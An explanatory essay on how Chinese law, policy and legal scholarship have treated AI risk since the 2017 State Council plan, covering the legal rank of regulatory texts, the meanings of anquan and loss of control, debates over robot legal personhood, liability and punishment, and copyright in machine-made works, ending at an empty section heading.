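# How Chinese legal and academic debate on AI risk has changed since 2017

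## What are the documents, journals and institutions in this debate, and what does anquan mean?

Chinese lawyers, scientists and officials have argued in print about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2017. In July of that year the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI strategy, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Law journals soon carried articles on whether a robot could be a legal person, meaning a holder of rights and duties in its own name, and on who owns works made by machines. By 2026 the debate had shifted, and draft laws, statements by senior scientists and official frameworks dealt with catastrophic risk and with machines that people might be unable to stop.

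Outsiders follow this change because they want to know whether China would accept an international safety commitment, meaning a promise to other states or to an international body to limit, test, report or oversee advanced AI. That depends on whether the people who shape Chinese policy are willing to accept such a promise and carry it out. The evidence needs careful reading because a professor, a ministry and the head of the Communist Party can all use the same phrase, with very different consequences.

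### The institutions

Under its *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passes basic laws on crime, civil matters and state institutions, and its Standing Committee passes most of the rest. A bill before the Standing Committee normally needs three rounds of deliberation, and the leadership may drop a bill delayed for two years by disagreement. This process is slow for a technology like AI, and most Chinese rules on AI have come from lower-level bodies.

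The State Council, which heads the government, assigned the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry out the 2017 Plan. From 2020, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services, took the lead with rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. According to Singer and Sheehan (2025) in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, the CAC had to share responsibility for AI policy with the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

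These bodies had different concerns, so it matters a good deal which of them represents China in talks. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Colville of the China Media Project that before ChatGPT only the science ministry referred to loss of human control, while AI regulation at the CAC was about managing public opinion. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side at AI talks with the United States in Geneva in May 2024. According to Singer and Sheehan, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss safety, the Chinese delegation had other priorities, and the talks stalled.

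The Supreme People's Court tells lower courts how to read the law. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, issues the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks and countermeasures. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) consider TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

### How much force a text has

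Titles such as "measures", "provisions" and "opinions" do not reliably show a document's legal rank, and the Library of Congress (2014) advises readers to also check who issued it. The table runs roughly from documents with the strongest legal force to those with none.

| Text | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone; only the constitution ranks higher |
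| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binds everyone, but yields to a law |
| Judicial interpretation | Supreme People's Court | Lower courts apply it much like law |
| Departmental rule | CAC and the ministries | Binds companies, but yields to laws and regulations |
| Court judgment | Any court | Binds the parties to the case |
| Plan or "opinion" | State Council, Party, Supreme People's Court | Directs officials or judges |
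| National standard | Standards bodies, TC260 among them | Usually voluntary |
| Framework or technical document | TC260 | None of its own |
| Speech | Leaders | None |
| Scholars' draft of a law | Academics | None |

The CAC's AI measures are departmental rules under Chinese law, although English writers usually call them "regulations". The Premier signs administrative regulations, while department heads sign departmental rules, as the Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) explains. The legal status of judicial interpretations is less clear. Law.asia's *Translating the terms used to describe written law* points out that neither the constitution nor any statute gives them the effect of law, although the Supreme People's Court asserts that they have it. China Justice Observer's *What's Chinese Legal System?* (2020) ranks them level with administrative regulations.

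A voluntary text can gain force when a regulator relies on it. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng, a researcher at the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, says that CAC rules require developers of generative AI to assess their own services before filing them with the state, and that those assessments largely follow a TC260 technical document of February 2024. That document also encouraged developers to consider long-term risks such as deception by AI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble foreign AI safety institutes, reports that TC260 left these risks out of the first draft when it began turning the document into a national standard, which carries more authority. Language about extreme risk is therefore more significant in documents higher up the table.

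Political weight follows a different order, though. The Legislation Law puts all lawmaking under the Party's leadership. Speeches by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, are not law, but *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes how his 2018 call for AI that is safe (or secure), reliable and controllable set the goals that officials then worked towards. Ng counts the resolutions of Party plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee, among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. Such texts are good evidence of what the leadership intends, but weak evidence that companies have to do anything.

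### Law journals and the road into policy

A core journal is one on a recognised list, chiefly Nanjing University's Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index or Peking University Library's guide. Chinese universities count articles in listed journals when they hire and promote, which gives young scholars good reason to take up a subject that the State Council has just made a priority.

An example is *“电子人”法律主体论* ("On the Electronic Person as a Legal Subject"), which the Shanghai journal *Oriental Law* published in 2018. It was written by Guo Shaofei, an associate professor at Henan Normal University, with a grant from the same university. The article quotes the Plan in its opening paragraph and then proposes "electronic person" as the legal name for an AI system with standing of its own. None of this makes Guo a policy adviser, and the article is evidence of what a Chinese jurist could respectably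 argue in 2018, not of what any official believed.

Some academics take part more directly in lawmaking. When a bill raises specialised questions and needs a feasibility assessment, the legislature's committees must hold a meeting to hear experts' views. The legislature may also invite experts to help with drafting, or ask a research institution to write the whole draft. Bills are normally open for public comment for at least 30 days.

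Advisory posts probably matter more than any of this. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies and that company executives have less of a voice than in the United States. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, for example, chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which wrote a set of ethical norms in 2021. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as an important external adviser to the State Council.

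The best-documented case of officials listening to scholars is the CAC's draft rule on generative AI of April 2023, which would have made developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, and the final version of July 2023 adopted many of them, Singer and Sheehan report. But Baidu and other companies were quietly lobbying for similar changes, and the government badly wanted growth that year. The episode shows that the CAC will take scholars' advice to loosen a rule when industry wants the same change and the economy favors it. It doesn't show whether the CAC would take their advice to tighten a rule, which matters more for international commitments.

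### Three slippery words

Anquan (安全) is the ordinary Chinese word for both safety and security. English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from accidents and malfunctions and "security" for protection from enemies. A Chinese official can use anquan to mean either or both, and the word also covers the policing of political content online. Careful translators write "safety/security" when the meaning is unclear from context.

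*Anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security", so one heading in the 2017 Plan, 建立人工智能安全监管和评估体系, can be read in two ways. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the standard English version, has "Establish an AI security supervision and evaluation system", which sounds like work for the officials who protect state secrets. If "safety" is used instead, the heading seems to be about testing whether machines work without hurting anyone. The paragraph under it supports both readings, since it begins with national security and secrecy and goes on to ethics, algorithm design and product testing.

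In July 2024 a Party plenum called for the supervision of AI anquan in nearly the same Chinese words, and the Party's official translators chose "safety", as Sheehan notes. Someone reading only the English would see a shift from security to safety between 2017 and 2024. The Chinese word was the same in both years. (Analysts disagree about what Chinese officials now mean by it; China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that political security still comes first.)

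"Controllable" (可控, kekong) does not specify who is in control, whether the company that runs the system, the Chinese state or human beings in general. Sheehan found that for years the leadership's stock phrase about safe, reliable and controllable AI referred to national security and sovereign control over the technology. In 2021, by contrast, the science ministry's experts wrote that AI should always remain under human control. Sovereign control does not guarantee human control, because a state could have complete control of its AI industry and still build a system that nobody can switch off.

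The least settled term is loss of control (失控, shikong). Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, found no established definition of it for AI in the Chinese literature, even after several years of Chinese discussion of the risk. The entry, dated 28 December 2025, is in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

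Li starts from the dictionary sense of loss of control, which is simply the absence of control, and proposes a two-part definition in which an AI system does not run according to the goals that humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The "or" makes this definition very wide. A delivery robot that keeps going to the wrong address meets the first part even if any passer-by can turn it off. Only the second part describes what worries safety researchers, a system that people can no longer direct, correct or stop. Li also lists a use of the term for knowledge of weapons, such as nuclear or biological weapons, that extremists might obtain through a model. In that use, the knowledge is out of control, even though the model may be working perfectly.

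The entry ends with two tests from international law for deciding when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts in question. Li suggests replacing the group with "the AI system". The tests fit AI awkwardly because courts use them to decide who is responsible, not whether anyone could have stepped in. The choice of test also changes the answer. If a company builds an AI agent, equips it and plans its work, and the agent then does something that nobody ordered, the company had overall control of the agent but not effective control of the act.

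### What the State Council wrote in 2017

The State Council sent the Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*, 2017) to provincial governments and ministries and instructed them to implement it. The government called it a guideline in its English notice, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017). That is roughly accurate, because the Plan directed officials and gave companies no new legal duties.

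Most of the State Council's 2017 AI plan is industrial policy. The State Council wanted China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It also wanted the first ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, an initial body of law and a capacity for "anquan assessment and control" by 2025, and a more complete regulatory system by 2030.

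The passage the law journals focused on is in the fifth part, on supporting measures. After calling for research on civil and criminal liability, the State Council asks for a system of traceability and accountability, and in the same sentence asks officials to clarify the "AI legal subject" (人工智能法律主体) and the related rights, duties and responsibilities. Guo reads this as grounds for treating AI itself as a legal subject. The Chinese also allows a more ordinary reading, that officials should establish which people and companies are legally responsible for AI, and the preceding words about accountability favour that reading. Either way, the State Council asked for clarification, and a law declaring that no machine can be a legal subject would also have provided it.

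Readers of the English version could miss all this. DigiChina has "clarify the main body of AI", and the legal question disappears.

The Plan also uses the vocabulary of control. A paragraph in its first part on the uncertainties of AI lists disruption to jobs, law and social ethics, privacy, and the norms of international relations. It ends with a call to ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" (安全、可靠、可控发展). The Plan therefore contained both vocabularies of the later debate, the legal subject and controllability, from the start.

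The three adjectives did not yet have all their later meanings. In the Chinese sentence they describe the *development* of AI, not AI systems, and in a later passage the State Council likewise tells officials to keep that development within a range that is anquan and controllable. In both passages, the government is controlling how the technology develops. The word shikong (loss of control) does not appear in the Plan. Among the risks, the State Council gave priority to employment in the near term and to the effect on social ethics in the long term.

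The one exception is a sentence on global governance, in which the State Council calls for research on "robot alienation" (机器人异化) and safety/security supervision, as major problems that countries share, and for deeper cooperation on international rules. Alienation (yihua) is the Marxist term for what happens when a product becomes a power over the people who made it. The State Council did not explain the phrase, and two words are weak evidence of early concern about loss of control. Still, officials had already listed the problem as one for states to work on together when they had barely begun to regulate AI at home.

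## Why did Chinese jurists ask in 2017 whether a robot could be a legal person?

Chinese civil law distinguishes subjects from objects. Subjects, which include companies as well as people, own property, make contracts and pay for the damage they cause. Objects are the things they own and trade. A self-driving car or a program that writes poetry counts as an object, but by 2017 some lawyers doubted that this could last. Guo, who proposed the "electronic person", argued that the answers to several open questions depended on whether the machine was a subject or an object, including who holds the copyright in its output, who is liable for the harm it does and whether a contract it concludes is valid. Any rights and duties arising from an object must belong to some person or company, while a machine that is a subject can own property, take on obligations and sign contracts in its own name.

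The Chinese language may have made the idea of robot personhood easier to entertain. The word for robot, jiqiren (机器人), literally means "machine person", and it ends in the same character as the legal terms for a natural person (ziranren) and a legal person (faren). Guo chose dianziren, "electronic person", partly to match these terms. "Artificial person" could also describe a company, and "robot" left out AI systems that have no mechanical body.

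### The events behind the question

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie the following year. Guo opens with these matches and writes that afterward the whole of society was talking about AI.

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil-law rules for robots. Parliament asked for a study of several legal options, including eventually making at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. Guo reports this accurately, but other Chinese authors wrote that Parliament had demanded electronic personhood, when it had only asked for the option to be studied. Sun Zhanli (2018), a law professor in Guangdong, makes this mistake in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("On the Legal Personality of Intelligent Robots"), and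 adds that the robots were to have rights such as copyright.

In October 2017, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot that could imitate 62 facial expressions but couldn't move around freely. Shi Guanbin (2019), a law professor at Hainan University, points out in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On Civil Legal Personhood for AI") that Sophia's developers had planned its clever remarks in advance for publicity. By then, papers on legal personhood for AI routinely cited Sophia as a precedent.

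The question came from abroad. Shi recounts how the American jurist Lawrence Solum worked through it in 1992 with a series of thought experiments. In March 2017, a comment in the *Beijing Youth Daily* (北京青年报, 2017) called for clear criteria on whether AI could be a legal subject. Four months later, the State Council told officials in its Plan to clarify the same thing. *Oriental Law* published its first major article on the subject, by Yuan Zeng, in the fifth issue of 2017, probably before Sophia became a Saudi citizen.

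The Plan probably mattered more for the volume of writing. Shi describes a surge of articles from 2017 on, and Southwest University of Political Science and Law set up the country's first AI law school that year. By mid-2018 Sun could list ten positions on robot personhood. Liu Yanhong (2019) attacked much of this literature in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Law Research"), complaining that researchers who saw AI everywhere were producing a lot of academic froth.

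### The case for an electronic person

Guo defines an electronic person as a machine or system, made with electronic technology, that has features of human intelligence and acts autonomously. The autonomy condition excludes cash machines, which follow fixed steps, even though American model laws of 1999 have a category of "electronic agents" for such devices. The definition is still broad enough to cover both weak AI, which handles particular tasks and was the only kind that existed in 2018, and strong AI, a hypothetical machine with human-level abilities.

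Guo argues from precedent, legal history and the elements of legal personhood. One precedent is Paro, a robot seal that keeps old people company in Japan and was entered in a household register in 2010 with its inventor as its father. Another is a February 2016 letter in which the American road-safety regulator told Google that the software in its self-driving car could count as the "driver". Guo also cites the European resolution and Sophia, but concedes that such cases are few and that some are only proposals. The precedents are weaker than Guo concedes. Paro's entry looks like a friendly gesture, and the American regulator was answering a question from Google about how vehicle safety standards applied to its cars, not letting the software own property or owe debts.

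The historical argument is better. The class of legal subjects has changed over time and, on Guo's reading, has at various points included animals and lifeless things, so it could also include a machine. This shows that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, but gives no reason to do so.

Guo argues that existing legal subjects share an underlying entity, certain capacities and a moral element, and that AI has all three. Guo infers this from outward behaviour. A driverless car slows for traffic, waits at red lights and steers around pedestrians, so in Guo's view it perceives, judges and decides much as a human driver does, and whether it is aware of its own awareness matters less. The argument works if behaving as though one followed a rule is the same as following it, but critics deny that the two are the same.

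Zhang Yujie (张玉洁) made a bolder historical claim in *Oriental Law* in late 2017, that a difference of species was no longer a legal obstacle to holding rights. Jia Jian (2021) quotes this line in *被害者視角* ("The Victim's Perspective"), an essay on whether criminal law should protect AI. According to Shi, Zhang placed robot rights in a historical sequence after the rights of slaves, women and animals and explained the sequence by the theory that strength defines rights. The theory fits the sequence poorly, because animals have gained some legal protection without gaining any strength. Even if strength does define rights, the theory only predicts which rights powerful robots will get, without showing that anyone owes them those rights.

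### Personhood in part, or in stages

Yuan Zeng (袁曾) proposed limited legal personality for AI as a compromise. According to Sun's summary of the 2017 article, Yuan reasoned that AI can act independently and so qualifies for rights and duties, but can bear the consequences of its acts only to a limited extent. Yuan also proposed special liability rules, compulsory insurance, human-centred supervision and an AI Development Law, so that the technology would develop "within a controllable range". Here, "controllable" means that people would control AI through law, partly by giving it this limited legal status.

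Yuan (2020) restated the position in *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视* ("Revisiting the Legal Personality of AI from the Functional Perspective"), which the journal had received in October 2018. Yuan now describes personality as a device that the law grants when it solves a practical problem, as it did for companies. But Yuan also makes "piercing the AI veil" the first rule of liability. In company law, piercing the veil means disregarding the company's separate personality and holding the shareholders liable. Judges do this only in exceptional cases, because otherwise there would be little point in having companies. If courts are to start by disregarding a robot's personality, it's hard to see what purpose that personality serves.

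A related proposal, *论机器人的法律人格* ("On the Legal Personality of Robots"), came from Shanghai University's law school in May 2018. It classifies AI as a legal object in principle but would treat it as a legal subject in specified situations, by legal fiction. A legal fiction is a statement that the law treats as true because it is useful, such as that a company is a person.

Sun used the same materials to set out three stages. Under present law, a machine would need autonomous consciousness and the ability to express its own intentions to be a legal person, and Sun thinks it is too early to legislate. For now the "tool theory" applies, so a case opened automatically by a court's software counts as opened by the court. As machines move partly out of human control, a "control theory" takes over, and a robot may hold particular rights, most likely copyright. Sun's example is Xiaoice, the Microsoft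 chatbot that published a book of poems in May 2017. Giving Xiaoice the copyright would in practice put the poems in the public domain. If strong AI arrives, the law will have to resort to the "fiction theory" and give robots a legal personality like a company's. Sun writes that by then robots may simply obtain legal personality, if the term still exists, rather than be granted it by people.

Sun is uneasy about using consciousness as the test. Engineers can't follow how a learning system reaches its decisions, but nobody can fully follow how a brain does either, and people still credit each other with minds. Sun tentatively suggests asking instead how human-like the robot has become. This would be easier to apply, but a manufacturer can make a simple machine very human-like, as Sophia's did.

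Sun's survey also has room for people who found the whole discussion unnecessary. Zheng Ge argued that a human being always pays in the end, whatever the law calls the robot, so its personality is superfluous. Hao Tiechuan compared AI to the Monkey King of the classic novel *Journey to the West* and humanity to the Buddha and the monk who keep him in check. People can make AI and can destroy it, so it remains an instrument of labour. (The Monkey King gives his masters a great deal of trouble first, which may be why the comparison appeals to both sides.)

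### The case against: robots are closer to animals than to companies

The most careful argument against personhood is *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("Jurisprudential Reflections on the Legal Status of AI Agents"), published in *Oriental Law* in July 2019 by Feng Jie, a lecturer at Tianjin University of Commerce. Feng (2019) starts from the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen's view that law orders human behaviour by requiring, forbidding and permitting acts. On this view, a "person" is only shorthand for a bundle of the resulting rights and duties. Feng compares using this shorthand to taking out a common factor in algebra.

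Rights and duties have no effect, however, unless their holder can respond to them. Exercising a right requires knowing of it and being able to choose, and fulfilling a duty requires knowing of it, considering the consequences of a breach and adjusting. Feng calls this the capacity of will and makes it the factual condition of personhood. Personhood also has a normative condition, a legal qualification to hold rights and duties, which the law confers for reasons of policy. The factual condition is necessary but not sufficient, since slaves had the capacity of will but the law withheld the qualification. This also answers the comparison between robots and slaves, because abolition removed a legal bar from people who could already choose and answer for themselves. On Feng's view, a robot does not meet the factual condition, so the question of legal qualification does not arise.

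A company is a legal person even though it has no mind, but it acts through human directors, whose acts the law attributes to it. Its will is therefore human, and so are the interests it serves. No human plays the directors' role for a strong AI system, which people have made but which acts on its own. If anything, the law attributes the system's acts to its owner.

Feng compares robots with animals and chooses the hardest case, the chimpanzee, which can recognise itself in mirrors, mourn its dead and learn from consequences. A chimpanzee beaten for taking another's banana will stop doing it, but Feng argues that it has learned only that it can't get away with it, not that it ought not to. In Feng's view, the same is true of robots. A learning system may extract regularities from thousands of cases and adjust its behaviour in response to penalties, but a regularity isn't a norm, and the robot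 has no concept of "ought". This argument could be aimed at Guo's example of the car at the red light.

Feng also rejects any halfway status. Companies have fewer rights than people do, but they are fully legal subjects. Giving robots "limited personality" would restrict how many rights they have, but it wouldn't avoid the question of whether they can have rights at all.

Newborn babies are a problem for this argument because they have no idea of "ought", yet they are legal persons everywhere. Shi makes this point against other opponents of robot personhood, but it also applies to Feng's factual condition. The natural reply is that a parent or guardian acts for the child, and Feng does model companies on the way a guardian's acts are attributed to a ward. But if that is enough for a baby, a legislature could appoint a guardian for a robot. *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* ("Rethinking the Legal Status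 of AI", 2024) proposes making AI a person of limited capacity under guardianship, as generative systems come closer to general intelligence. *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* ("An Ontological Analysis of Whether Generative AI Can Be a Subject"), by Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025), opposes AI personhood on other grounds, arguing that subjecthood and dignity are unique to human beings.

If guardianship can fill the gap, Feng's argument from will no longer settles the question, and it has to be decided on policy grounds. Shi reaches roughly this position after reviewing both camps. Shi finds no barrier in legal theory or ethics to making AI a legal subject, but no pressing need to do it either. Shi's test is whether it would serve human interests better than the existing rules.

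### A robot injures a bystander

Whether a robot can be a legal person could affect who is liable when it injures someone. For example, a self-driving delivery robot might swerve onto the pavement and break a pedestrian's leg, for reasons no engineer can explain.

Feng sees three ways to pay the pedestrian without making the robot a legal person. The owner can pay, or the manufacturer if the design was defective, or a user who misused the machine. They can also set up a compensation fund, alone or together, but the pedestrian then recovers no more than the fund holds. Or the law can require insurance, as it does for cars, which spreads the cost across society. A legislature could also combine insurance with a fund that covers what the insurance doesn't.

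If a robot is a legal person, it must pay compensation itself, but it starts with no assets. Shi (2018) proposed a solution in *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* ("On Copyright Protection for Works Created by Intelligent Robots") and developed it in the 2019 article. Under this proposal, every robot leaves the factory with compulsory insurance, which works like a company's registered capital. The owner holds the robot's earnings and may spend them, but if the robot injures someone, those earnings can be used for compensation once the insurance has paid. The owner may then insure the robot again. If the insurer refuses, the robot must withdraw from civil life, and an owner who lets it operate uninsured is jointly liable for everything it does.

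| Position | Who pays the pedestrian | From what |
|---|---|---|
| Guo | The robot, with the people behind it liable indirectly and to a reduced extent | Property that the law must first let it own |
| Yuan | The robot in principle, but courts look first to the people behind it | Compulsory insurance |
| Sun, for today's robots | Whoever uses the robot as a tool | Their own property |
| Feng | Owner, manufacturer or user | Their own property, a fund or compulsory insurance |
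| Shi, if the law made robots persons | The robot | Insurance first, then its earnings |

Under almost any of these schemes, the same insurer may well pay the pedestrian. The schemes differ once the insurance runs out. Personhood can protect the owner from further claims, as incorporation protects shareholders, and leave the pedestrian to bear the rest of the loss. Feng thinks this would be absurd for pets, because an owner could set aside a small sum as the dog's "independent property" and tell the person it has bitten that there is no more. But Feng's own compensation fund also has a ceiling, which Feng accepts as a burden society may bear to help the robot industry grow. Refusing personhood therefore doesn't guarantee full compensation, because liability can be capped without it.

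In the Japanese journal *比較法学* ("Comparative Law"), Feng Jue discusses a proposal that manufacturers, developers and drivers pay into a fund that would count as a self-driving car's own property. Feng Jue opposes legal personhood on this basis and puts the burden of proof on those who want to create it. That seems right. The money would come from the same people who would otherwise have paid, so supporters have to show what a new legal person adds.

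### Can anyone punish a robot?

The argument had higher stakes in criminal law, because punishment needs an offender while compensation needs only money. The best-known advocate of criminal liability for robots was Liu Xianquan (刘宪权), a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. In a survey of criminal liability that appeared in Japanese as *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* ("Changes in Criminal Liability in the Age of AI"), he places ordinary robots "yesterday", weak AI "today" and strong AI "tomorrow". His theory of robot liability concerns strong AI. According to Feng, Liu holds that a strong AI product could understand what it was doing and control its behaviour, and so could commit harmful acts beyond what its designers had programmed. Criminal lawyers look for the same capacities for understanding and control in a human offender.

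Feng replies that a prison sentence or a forced apology would mean nothing to a robot. The robot might classify its act as illegal and avoid it next time, but it would never think "I was wrong", and Feng holds that punishment deters and educates only through that kind of understanding. Conceding that the robot might avoid the act weakens the argument, because the public would then get much of what it wants from punishment. A better objection is that engineers could achieve the same result without a trial, by retraining the robot or switching it off.

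Chinese courts can fine a company for a crime and imprison the managers responsible. The Israeli jurist Gabriel Hallevy has argued, by analogy with corporate crime, that robots can be criminally liable too. Feng answers that people commit a company's crimes and feel the effect of its fines, and that neither is true of a robot.

Ye Liangfang, a professor at Zhejiang University, gave three reasons in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗?* ("Is AI a Qualified Subject of Criminal Liability?") why robots can't be criminally liable: AI is highly capable only in single fields, it can't acquire consciousness or free will, and it can't feel the pleasure of crime or the pain of punishment. General-purpose models have since made the first reason outdated, but the other two don't depend on how capable a system is.

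In *人工智能时代刑法归责的走向* ("The Direction of Criminal Attribution in the Age of AI"), Chu Chencheng (2018), an associate professor at Anhui University, examined whether a robot's developer should be liable for negligence if nobody can punish the robot itself. Existing law, interpreted slightly more broadly, can handle cases where people use AI as a tool. It is harder to apply to what Chu calls the self-controlling type of robot, which has discretion, learns and adapts, so nobody can predict its particular actions.

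To find the delivery robot's developer negligent, a court would have to find that the developer breached a duty of care and could have foreseen the danger. Chu argues that compliance with industry standards doesn't settle whether the developer breached that duty, because private bodies write those standards through opaque procedures, though a developer who sincerely relied on them may not have been aware of doing wrong. Anyone can foresee that a self-driving machine may hurt somebody somehow. If that vague expectation is enough, every developer is negligent from the day of sale. If the law requires more specific foresight, perhaps nobody foresaw this swerve, and the pedestrian's injury has no offender. Chu calls this the attribution gap in negligence.

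### How these articles discussed machines out of control

Catastrophic AI was a common topic in Chinese law journals well before 2020, but jurists treated it as outside the scope of legal analysis. Feng writes that the appearance of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in general, would begin the gradual disappearance of humanity from the earth. Guo cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, available in Chinese since 2015, and says that such a machine would dominate and might even rule human beings. Both then set the subject aside, Guo because AI was still some way short of the human level, and Feng because superintelligence would overturn the legal order and leave lawyers with nothing to analyse. Shi calls it foolish for humanity to write laws for a superintelligence with a mind of its own, since human law couldn't regulate it.

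As examples of nearer dangers, Feng cites a worker killed by a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, and American figures that link surgical robots to at least 144 deaths between 2000 and 2013. Sun mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into racist remarks in 2016. He also repeats a story that a chess computer electrocuted a Soviet champion in 1989 after losing to him, which looks like a tabloid invention. Most of these were industrial accidents or pranks, in which nobody had lost control of an intelligent system.

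Sun also cites a robot that refused human commands, which a laboratory at Tufts University near Boston showed to visitors in 2015. Sun takes the refusal as a sign that robots had begun to reason for themselves. Sun adds that many scientists hold back in such research to protect the developer's dominance, but that lawyers shouldn't rely entirely on this restraint. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the Tufts researchers had designed their robot to refuse unsafe instructions, such as walking off a table.

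Chu comes closer to the later concern. Chu writes that robots would begin to "break away from human control" near the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence, and asks whether existing rules could fully deal with that. But Chu is asking about rules of attribution, that is, whom the law can blame once humans have lost control, and does not discuss how they could keep it.

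Several of these articles treat loss of control as a reason to give machines legal status. Wu Handong, a leading intellectual-property scholar, wrote in 2017 that robots under the control of people or companies don't qualify for independent status. Sun infers from this that a robot outside such control might. Sun's own timetable gives machines more standing as people control them less. Guo concludes that AI's autonomy brings risks of unforeseeability and loss of control (shikong), and that treating such a system as an object would hold back the development of AI. A safety researcher would draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise, and would want the system restrained until someone could show that it was controllable.

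Some jurists did argue for prevention. Wu called for a legal order with anquan (safety/security) as its core value, mechanisms of risk control and a code of robot ethics, but these proposals were too general for a company to act on. Sun borrowed the British writer Calum Chace's argument that people needn't be certain of a bad outcome before they monitor developments and draw up contingency plans. This is the standard argument for taking precautions against advanced AI, and *Oriental Law* printed it in 2018. Sun used it to justify more research by lawyers.

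## Who owns what a machine creates, and why is that still unsettled?

Sun proposed letting the chatbot Xiaoice hold the copyright in its poems, which meant treating a program as at least partly a person. Most Chinese copyright lawyers looked for an answer that avoided this. The question already mattered in practice, because Tencent had been publishing financial news written by its program Dreamwriter since September 2015, and other websites could copy the articles in seconds.

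### What the copyright test asks

China's Copyright Law has no provision on AI, so courts start from its general definition of a "work". *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases this as an original intellectual creation that can be expressed in a certain form. An Ranran (2026) reports in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* ("The Top Court Clarifies Its Rules for AI Intellectual-Property Cases") that officials at the Supreme People's Court divide the definition into three elements: a human must have created the thing, it must be original, and it must have some form of expression.

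A work can be original under copyright law without being new. If two painters who have never met produce nearly identical pictures of the same harbour, each holds copyright in their own picture because each made their own choices. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, but anyone may use the idea itself.

Suppose someone types "a white cat asleep on a red sofa, evening light" into an image generator. The words describe an idea that any painter could borrow, while the program supplies the expression, which is the particular lines, colours and shadows. The picture clearly has a form of expression, but the other two elements depend on whether the person created it or only asked for it. Chinese law makes it harder to argue that the person created it because, as Ran and colleagues point out, "creation" means activity that *directly* produces the work.

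### The positions of 2017

The Xi'an journal *Science of Law* (法律科学) published articles on this question by four well-known jurists, Wang Qian, Yi Jiming, Liang Zhiwen and Wu Handong, in its fifth issue of 2017. Wang argued against protecting a machine's output because it results from applying algorithms, rules and templates, so it can't show an author's individuality and isn't a work.

Shi, who surveyed the debate in 2018, reports that opponents of protection compared programs with painters. Equally skilled painters who copy one photograph in the same style will never produce the same picture, they argued, and neither will one painter who copies it twice. A program given the same material will return the same result every time, so they concluded that it calculates rather than creates. Opponents also objected that a developer who already held copyright in the software would gain a second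 set of rights, in everything the software produced, for one intellectual effort.

Wang noted that if nobody discloses that a machine wrote an article, in practice a court will presume that the person named on it is the author and protect the article. Wang attributed this to the rules of evidence, not to a change in copyright law. But it means that denying protection to machine output gives people a reason to hide where it came from.

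Yi wanted to judge originality objectively, by the output itself, regardless of who or what had made it. According to Shi, Yi treated the output as derived from the designer's copyright in the software, much as a translation derives from a novel, but gave the rights to the machine's owner because giving them to the developer would discourage people from buying and using such machines. Liang went further and proposed rebuilding copyright around the reader, so that a text people read as a poem would not be excluded from protection because of its origin.

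In another journal the same year, Xiong Qi proposed treating the owner of an AI system as the author of what the system creates. The Copyright Law already treats a company as the author of a work made under its direction, if the work expresses the company's will and the company is responsible for it. Wu treated copyright as one part of a larger task of institutional design, alongside liability, privacy and safety/security. Wu proposed recognising content that a robot completed independently as a work and giving the rights to the people behind the robot, on the model of works that employees make in their jobs.

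Supporters of protection disagreed about theory but mostly agreed that a human being or a company should own the result. Shi says they were close to a consensus that it should belong to the machine's owner.

### Shi's indirect creation

Shi's own contribution was to argue that copyright in a robot's work does not depend on whether robots are legal persons. If they are not, Shi treats the robot's writing or painting as an indirect act of its owner. The model comes from criminal law, where someone who commits an offence by using another person as an instrument counts as the offender. Shi calls this "dominating conduct" (支配性行为). If robots are legal persons, the owner still holds the robot's earnings on its behalf.

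The parties can agree otherwise by contract. If one person owns the machine and another uses it to create something, the user gets the rights. This second rule turned out to be the important one, because almost nobody who uses an image generator today owns it.

Shi's case for protecting the output at all is weaker. Shi argues that if anyone could freely use what robots make, developers would have less reason to improve the robots. But developers can earn money by selling the software or charging for access, whoever owns the output. Shi also proposes that a machine's output should count as original if nothing like it has existed before. That would make novelty the test instead of the author's choices, so a program that prints random letters would easily pass.

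### Four cases and a refusal

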